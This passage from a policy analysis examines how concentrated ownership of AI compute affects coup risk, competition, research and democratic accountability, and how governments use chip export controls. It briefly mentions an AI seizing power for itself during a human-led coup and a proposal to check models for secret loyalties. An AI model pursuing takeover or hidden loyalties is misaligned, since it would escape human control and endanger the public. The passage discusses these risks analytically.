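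The delay grows if the rival can't get the same speed-up. A shortage of chips could cause that, because AIs that do research need chips both to run and to do experiments. If the rival can only work 1.5 times as fast as before, a year after its own speed-up it will be 12 months behind instead of six. At the end of 2025, however, OpenAI's lead in compute over DeepMind and Anthropic was too small to stop either of them from keeping up. Smaller developers would have more trouble, especially if OpenAI and Anthropic come to use most of the world's compute.

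### Does the owner or the user hold the power?

Owners and users of chips have different kinds of power. SpaceX could stop Anthropic's work at Colossus 1, but it can't direct Claude unless it also gets hold of the model.

The damage from a cut-off depends on how much of a developer's compute comes from one supplier. If Anthropic had added Colossus 1 to its end-of-2025 fleet, the site would have made up about a fifth of the total. Anthropic depended more on Amazon, whose Trainium2 chips alone provided about 44% of its compute if Epoch AI's assumptions are right.

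Both large developers have since added suppliers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026, while Anthropic added CoreWeave in April. Having several suppliers limits the loss if one withdraws, but the others may not have enough chips to make up for it, because customers have already reserved much of the world's cloud capacity under long-term contracts. A contract can deter a cut-off, since the supplier might have to pay damages, but it offers little protection once the notice period ends.

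Owners also have a lot to lose. A cloud company that cut off OpenAI or Anthropic would give up billions of dollars in revenue, and Amazon and Google would also damage their own investments in Anthropic. This mutual dependence is weaker during a shortage, when the owner can quickly find another customer, and when the owner has a competing model, as Google and SpaceX do. Small developers have much less protection. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes one comment warning that established companies could use their control of compute and exclusive supply deals to squeeze new laboratories.

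Under the coup argument, it is safer for different companies to own and use the chips. A developer that tried to seize power would need its cloud suppliers to keep the machines running, although a supplier could intervene only if it found out in time. Google has no such outside check because it owns both the chips and the model. The separation is also incomplete where a cloud company serves a developer's model itself, as when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on chips over which OpenAI has no operational control.

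### The case for fewer holders

Concentration could also make AI safer. A developer with a close rival may lose its lead if it pauses to test a model. A three-month pause would put it behind a rival that had been two months back, but it would still be nine months ahead of one that had been a year back. A developer with no rivals could test for as long as it liked. 80,000 Hours, which considers concentrated power one of the world's most pressing problems, accepts that competitive pressure is a major reason to fear that companies will neglect safety. It also accepts that the risk of a war between great powers would disappear if one country held all the power.

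Theft is harder to prevent when many organisations hold the same dangerous model. If each has a 5% chance of losing it in a given year, independently of the others, the probability of at least one theft is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^(number of holders)

If each holder independently had a 5% chance of having its model stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 14% with three holders and 64% with 20. One theft may be enough to lose control of a model, because nobody can recall it once copies have spread. Similarly, a single group that misused a model to build a biological weapon could kill huge numbers of people, however responsible everyone else was. Regulators would also find it easier to supervise a few companies closely than to find the one careless company among hundreds.

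Most of these benefits require something close to a monopoly. Five companies already own about 70% of the world's compute, but AI developers still race one another. Reducing ten developers to three wouldn't remove the pressure to hurry, and the three might race harder because each would have a real chance of winning everything. 80,000 Hours makes the related point that the struggle to become the only holder could make powerful people more willing to take dangerous risks.

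The arguments about theft and misuse also concern who has the models rather than who owns the chips. A government could restrict access to the most dangerous models even if many companies owned chips. One company could also own most of the chips and rent them to thousands of customers, who could each run whatever model they chose.

Fewer companies may be easier to inspect but harder to regulate. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a company the means and the motive to seek political power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that central control over compute could let established companies capture their regulators, suppress academic and open-source research, and help authoritarian governments abuse their power.

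Accepting a higher risk of a human takeover also wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk of an AI takeover. In a discussion under *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that people attempting a coup would have to trust their AI systems to carry it out, and couldn't easily use other humans to keep those systems in check. A badly designed AI might then seize power for itself.

Some proposals avoid both extremes. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted bodies, such as legislatures and auditors, while giving the public wide access to safer ones. It also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States and checking models for secret loyalties. Choosing the trusted bodies would be difficult, because stronger government oversight could prevent a coup by a company but make one by officials easier. The safety case for limiting who holds the most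 dangerous models is persuasive, but it is a much weaker reason to let a few companies own most of the chips.

### Competition and research

Concentrated compute can cause harm long before anyone could seize power. Entering the market is already expensive. Renting 100,000 H100e for a year would cost about $1.5 billion at the $1.70 per H100e-hour implied by OpenAI's spending in 2025, or $3.9 billion at the $4.50 that Google agreed to pay SpaceX. The OECD sees early signs of a dynamic market but expects the risks to competition to grow, partly because some developers have preferential partnerships with chip and cloud companies. Google's slump and recovery within one year suggest that competition is still strong among companies that can afford to take part.

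University researchers have much smaller budgets. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $8.4 million, not counting the experiments that usually come first. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) cites research finding that such costs limit the role of universities and small organisations in frontier AI. Companies' share of AI supercomputer performance has grown since 2019, which is consistent with this finding.

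Universities can study smaller models or ones that developers have released, so they don't need to match OpenAI's spending. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, is more concerned about the loss of independent scrutiny. Researchers who can't reproduce a company's results may be unable to challenge its claims, and those who rely on free cloud credits may choose topics that suit the provider. A provider's terms can also restrict what researchers study or allow the provider to suspend their accounts.

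Public compute can help limit the concentration of power. Garrido-Merchán (2026) cites the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* as examples. Both pool publicly funded capacity for researchers. The BigScience collaboration used a public supercomputer to train a large language model and released it under an open licence. Garrido-Merchán argues that the people who depend on shared compute should help set the rules for it, so that control doesn't simply pass from companies to the state. He acknowledges that scarce compute limits what such projects can do.

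### Democratic accountability

Marciniak doesn't treat concentration as a violation of rights in itself. He sees the greatest danger where people need a service, can't easily replace its provider, can't see how it makes decisions, and can't effectively challenge them. A city that runs its benefits system on one company's AI could meet all four conditions, even if that company owned few chips.

Dependence can also weaken governments. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* warns that AI labs could cut weaker states off from compute or models during a dispute over taxes or regulation. It adds that the labs understand their technology better than regulators do. Armed forces also increasingly rely on private infrastructure, which gives its owners a say in matters that voters expect their governments to decide.

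So far, there is better evidence of local conflicts over data centres than of companies overruling national governments. Marciniak reports a link between scarce grid capacity and delays in building homes in parts of London where data centres compete for electricity. Public authorities have also pushed back. Ireland's regulator adopted a new policy on connecting data centres to the grid, Ohio introduced special electricity tariffs for them, and a Chilean court required a planned data centre's environmental assessment to cover its effects on the climate.

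## Using concentration as a policy lever

Besides using electricity and planning rules, governments can decide who may buy or rent AI chips. This approach, known as compute governance, relies on there being only a few companies to regulate.

### Why chips are easier to control than algorithms

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, named four properties that make compute governable:

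- Governments can detect it, because training a large model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power.
- They can deny it to someone, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- They can count it, because each chip has a known speed.
- Few companies supply it.

The researchers rated compute high on all four. They did not rate data, algorithms or skilled people high on any. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, so a government can't take it back. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.

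The measurement evidence most strongly supports the claim that few companies supply compute, because Nvidia, TSMC and ASML each dominate a stage of production. A larger and more varied group owns the chips.

Detection works well for the biggest sites. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. Smaller sites often go unnoticed, as the gaps in Epoch AI's survey show.

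The operator of a data centre can easily count its chips, but outsiders have difficulty doing so, as Epoch AI's overestimate of Amazon's Trainium chips showed. The operator can also easily deny others access to the chips. However, a state that tries to deny chips to a whole country has to stop every reseller, and smuggled chips may make up a third of China's compute.

### Cloud companies as inspectors

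*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies do much of this work for the state, as banks do when they check customers' identities and block suspicious payments. A cloud company would protect models from theft, record who uses how much compute, verify what large customers are doing, and cut off those who break the rules.

Record keeping is the easiest of these jobs, because cloud companies already need most of the information for billing. Heim and colleagues also think basic data on how the hardware is running would probably be enough to tell a large training run from inference and to count its operations. A cloud company can't tell what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a required safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data. Future techniques might let customers prove these things without revealing anything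 else.

The proposal works best when the cloud company and the developer are separate. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI had just over half of the five frontier developers' compute, and they mainly used their own companies' chips. Heim and colleagues want the duties to apply to internal use as well, but then Google would be inspecting itself. Even a separate cloud company may not be neutral. SpaceX, for example, would have a commercial interest in finding that Anthropic, its customer and competitor, had broken a rule.

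### From selling chips to renting them

Export controls are the main use of the lever so far. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. Chinese companies could not own such chips but could still rent them through the cloud, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

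The United States then both loosened and tightened its chip export controls within a year. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales of some chips to China (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The conditions, printed in the Federal Register (2026), capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to American users. An independent laboratory had to test every shipment, and applicants had to list remote users from China and several other countries. In May BIS tightened its position on companies abroad. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence wherever it operates.

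BIS's rule of 19 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, covers rented compute. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site will provide a significant amount of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

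"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The unit is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. For the H100 at 8 bits:

1,980 × 8 = 15,840 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 = about 760 H100s

The threshold of 760 H100s is equivalent to about 300 B200s, or slightly more than four racks. Running at a third of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take about 230 days to do 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold allows small projects but not the training of a competitive frontier model. It is also far too low to enforce by satellite, because this many chips and their supporting equipment need only about one megawatt.

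Enforcement therefore depends on companies checking their customers. Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns a customer. The factories have to check because a Chinese designer could otherwise order chips from them. The rule also leaves some designers fewer ways to show that a chip isn't meant for a data centre.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on a social network. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to slow the development of advanced models, but enforcing it requires knowing how the chips are used. A company could use the same GPUs for recommendations during the day and for training at night. Checking for this is the verification job that Heim and colleagues described, and a cloud company that found a violation would lose a paying customer.

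A second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

### The first weeks

Most of the reported effects are still expectations. A week after the rule took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) relied on unnamed sources, who said the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad. Moonshot may avoid or delay that loss, because licences are possible and existing arrangements could continue until February.

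Another developer, Z.AI, had already missed its planned November release of a new flagship model. One source partly blamed better defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on answers from a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic had been making distillation harder before the chip rule existed. The same source thought the rule could now push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes pressure from both the US government and American competitors, so any slowdown in Chinese releases this winter will be hard to attribute to chips alone.

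Lenders reacted faster than developers. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion, for data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, though none had been cancelled. Malaysia has a lot to lose, since it attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the country's trade minister nevertheless told operators to comply with the rules.

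Some Asian data centres have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times. It also cites an index in which the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7% from the end of October, to $7.19. Lower Chinese demand could explain the fall, but prices this volatile can move 7% for many reasons.

### How much gets past the controls

Besides using smuggled chips, Chinese companies have rented GPUs from Western clouds, and the November rule targets these rentals. Renting may be easier to stop than smuggling, because a cloud company has to keep serving its customer, while a smuggler needs to deceive the seller only once.

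Chips made in China are the only source of compute that American companies can't cut off by refusing to sell or rent, but the supply is small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce only about 1% as much compute as Nvidia through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as China produced for it, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. McGuire used different production assumptions and also found that Huawei was falling behind. These results show how powerful a lever a concentrated supply chain can be, since three companies make nearly all of the world's HBM and the United States restricted its export in December 2024.

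But a restricted buyer can still get chips even when there is only one supplier. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Each Ascend 910C chip contains two dies, so these were enough for almost 1.5 million chips.

The government's decisions about legal sales could matter more than any of these leaks. McGuire calculated that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The January cap makes that number unlikely, because Nvidia had shipped only four million Hopper GPUs of all kinds outside China by October 2025, so half of its American H200 sales up to then must have been well under two million. Still, one million H200s would exceed Huawei's expected output for 2026.

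Better algorithms weaken the controls over time, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose a model takes 50,000 H100s to train today, and the requirement halves every year. After about six years, 760 H100s, the threshold in the November rule, would be enough to train an equally good model in the same time. If the requirement fell by two-thirds a year, reaching that point would take less than four years.

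Sastry and colleagues point out that this matters less if the aim is to control whoever has the best models, because the leaders also use better algorithms and keep adding chips. McGuire estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Chip controls can therefore delay a rival's access to a dangerous ability but not prevent it permanently. They are close to useless against specialised models that need little compute. The protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, which 760 H100s could do in less than three days.

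Distillation is another way to save compute. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, warns that the growing use of distillation in China could undercut the chip controls. The few developers whose models are worth copying are best placed to defend against it, regardless of who owns the chips.

Developers can also spread their work over many sites. A Chinese company that rented 750 H100e from each of 100 separate data centres would have 75,000, with each site just below the threshold. The rule tries to prevent this by adding together "linked" data centres, which share work and data over a network. But if the sites had different owners, each owner might know only about its own 750. Spreading out the chips slows training, although Sastry and colleagues expect better methods to reduce this slowdown.

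It is harder to say how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, according to McGuire. That is good evidence that the controls hinder Chinese developers. But the best Chinese models are only months behind, so the controls haven't stopped China from competing.

### Withdrawing a model

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called only for a voluntary framework, under which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026)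 argues that the result was, in practice, a licensing system.

The withdrawal took effect quickly, and the models were unavailable for 19 days. But it seems to have worked because there were few developers, not because compute was concentrated. The government could have given Anthropic the same order if it had rented its chips from a thousand different companies. If 50 companies had offered equally capable models, withdrawing two models would have achieved little, and the government would have needed dozens of orders.

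It also helped that Anthropic is an American company and had not published the models' weights, so it could still withdraw the models. Sastry and colleagues consider rules on model use inadequate by themselves because someone may steal or release the weights, and a copy can run on relatively few chips. An order like the one in June would not have affected such copies.

Compute may have mattered as an unspoken, untested threat. If Anthropic had refused, the government could have turned to Amazon, Google and Anthropic's other suppliers, and a developer without chips can't serve its users. The November rule also removed the export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025, so American export law now has more detailed provisions for chips than for models.

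On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The American rule, by contrast, targets remote use of chips that never enter China. The Chinese draft also exempts technology that is already public, which is sensible because China couldn't recall it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters have to register in advance until a final list takes effect.

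China has leverage over companies within its legal reach, many of which publish their models' weights. China could limit what these companies release next, but that would give it little influence over American developers, who don't depend on Chinese models. It has more influence through materials such as gallium.

### More owners or fewer?

Governments that want to use concentration as a lever are often also trying to reduce it. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that American and British competition authorities were already looking into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Many countries also want "sovereign" compute, meaning capacity they control or at least have within their borders. Both policies aim to increase the number of compute holders, which would make the work of inspectors and export officials harder.

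The table shows how some simple versions of these policies would affect the measured shares. Each row starts from the end-of-2025 estimates and makes one change. None is an actual proposal.

| Change | Five largest owners | HHI for owners | Other effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 71% | 1,260 | |
| Google splits into two equal owners | 66% | 950 | Neither half could supply DeepMind as fully |
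| 20 governments outside the US each buy 100,000 new H100e | 65% | 1,040 | Share located in the US falls from 72% to 65% |
| Microsoft builds and owns the same 2 million H100e abroad | 74% | 1,410 | Share located in the US falls from 72% to 65% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic take over 400,000 H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad | 71% | 1,260 | The two developers' share of use rises from 18% to 21% |
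| A licence limits frontier work to three developers, who rent Meta's and SpaceXAI's share | 71% | 1,260 | HHI for users rises from at least 330 to at least 500 |

Sovereign compute can raise or lower concentration depending on who owns it. If Microsoft builds the data centres, a country gets chips within its borders and some legal power over them, but Microsoft's share of the world's compute grows. The table also assumes that the two million H100e are additional. In a shortage, governments might instead buy chips that the hyperscalers would have bought, reducing the five largest owners' share to 61%.

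In these examples, export enforcement and safety licensing affect who uses the chips but leave the ownership figures unchanged. A competition authority that watched only ownership would not see the effects of either.

The November rule shows how these aims can conflict. A Malaysian cloud company now needs an American licence to buy advanced chips in Malaysia, while Microsoft can avoid one if the seller files a report. This makes enforcement simpler for BIS, which has more power over American companies. It also gives the hyperscalers an advantage over local competitors in five countries and makes those countries' sovereign-compute plans depend on decisions in Washington. Heim and colleagues expected oversight of cloud companies to have only a limited effect on competition, because it would apply to very large workloads. A threshold of four racks covers many more companies than they had in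 mind.

The policies conflict less when they act on different parts of the supply chain. Export controls work mainly through chip designers, TSMC and the makers of memory and equipment, while competition authorities mostly look at cloud companies and developers. Akimitsu argues that these authorities couldn't do much about the most concentrated suppliers, because those suppliers are under foreign or state control. The United States could therefore split up Google's cloud without losing its ability to stop Nvidia's sales to China. A foreign programme to build rival chip factories would threaten that ability more, and Sastry and colleagues warn that denying chips to a country gives it a reason to start one.

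### The lever in careless hands

A careless or abusive government could misuse any feature that makes compute a useful policy lever. Records of who trains which models could help officials find dangerous projects, but they could also reveal a newspaper's investigation of those officials. A government that can cut off companies' compute for ignoring safety rules could also do so to punish them for criticising the president. Sastry and colleagues warn that central control over compute could help governments suppress dissent.

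Concentration increases this danger. All five hyperscalers are American, so one administration has legal power over the owners of about 71% of the world's compute. If all five obeyed an order to drop a customer, that customer would have to find chips among the remaining 29%, much of which is in China or already in use.

A government using this lever is more likely to make ordinary mistakes than to act tyrannically. The United States loosened its chip controls in January and tightened them in November. Each decision may have been defensible, but data centres take years to build and pay off, and the Asian lenders had agreed to finance some of them days before the rules changed. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made "contestable" claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies had been legal, so some operators could face penalties for business they had thought was allowed.

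The government also made the rule in an unusual way. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a CFR fellow who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. Having other agencies write a rule may leave out the officials who know best how companies evade controls, though that alone doesn't make the rule bad. The rule took effect on the day it was published, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment.

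Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments leave small-scale computing alone, protect private information, and control chips only where acting after the harm would be too late. They also suggest giving affected companies fair procedures and reviewing the technical limits regularly. The November rule does some of this, since it has a minimum size and an exception for recommender systems. But case-by-case licensing gives officials a lot of discretion, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting one other senior official.

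The threshold will also cover ever smaller customers unless BIS raises it. If chips keep becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, the compute needed to reach 12 million units will cost only about a quarter as much in five years. A rule that now affects companies renting four racks of B200s would then apply to many ordinary businesses. Officials would have many more applications to judge, and many more companies would depend on their goodwill.
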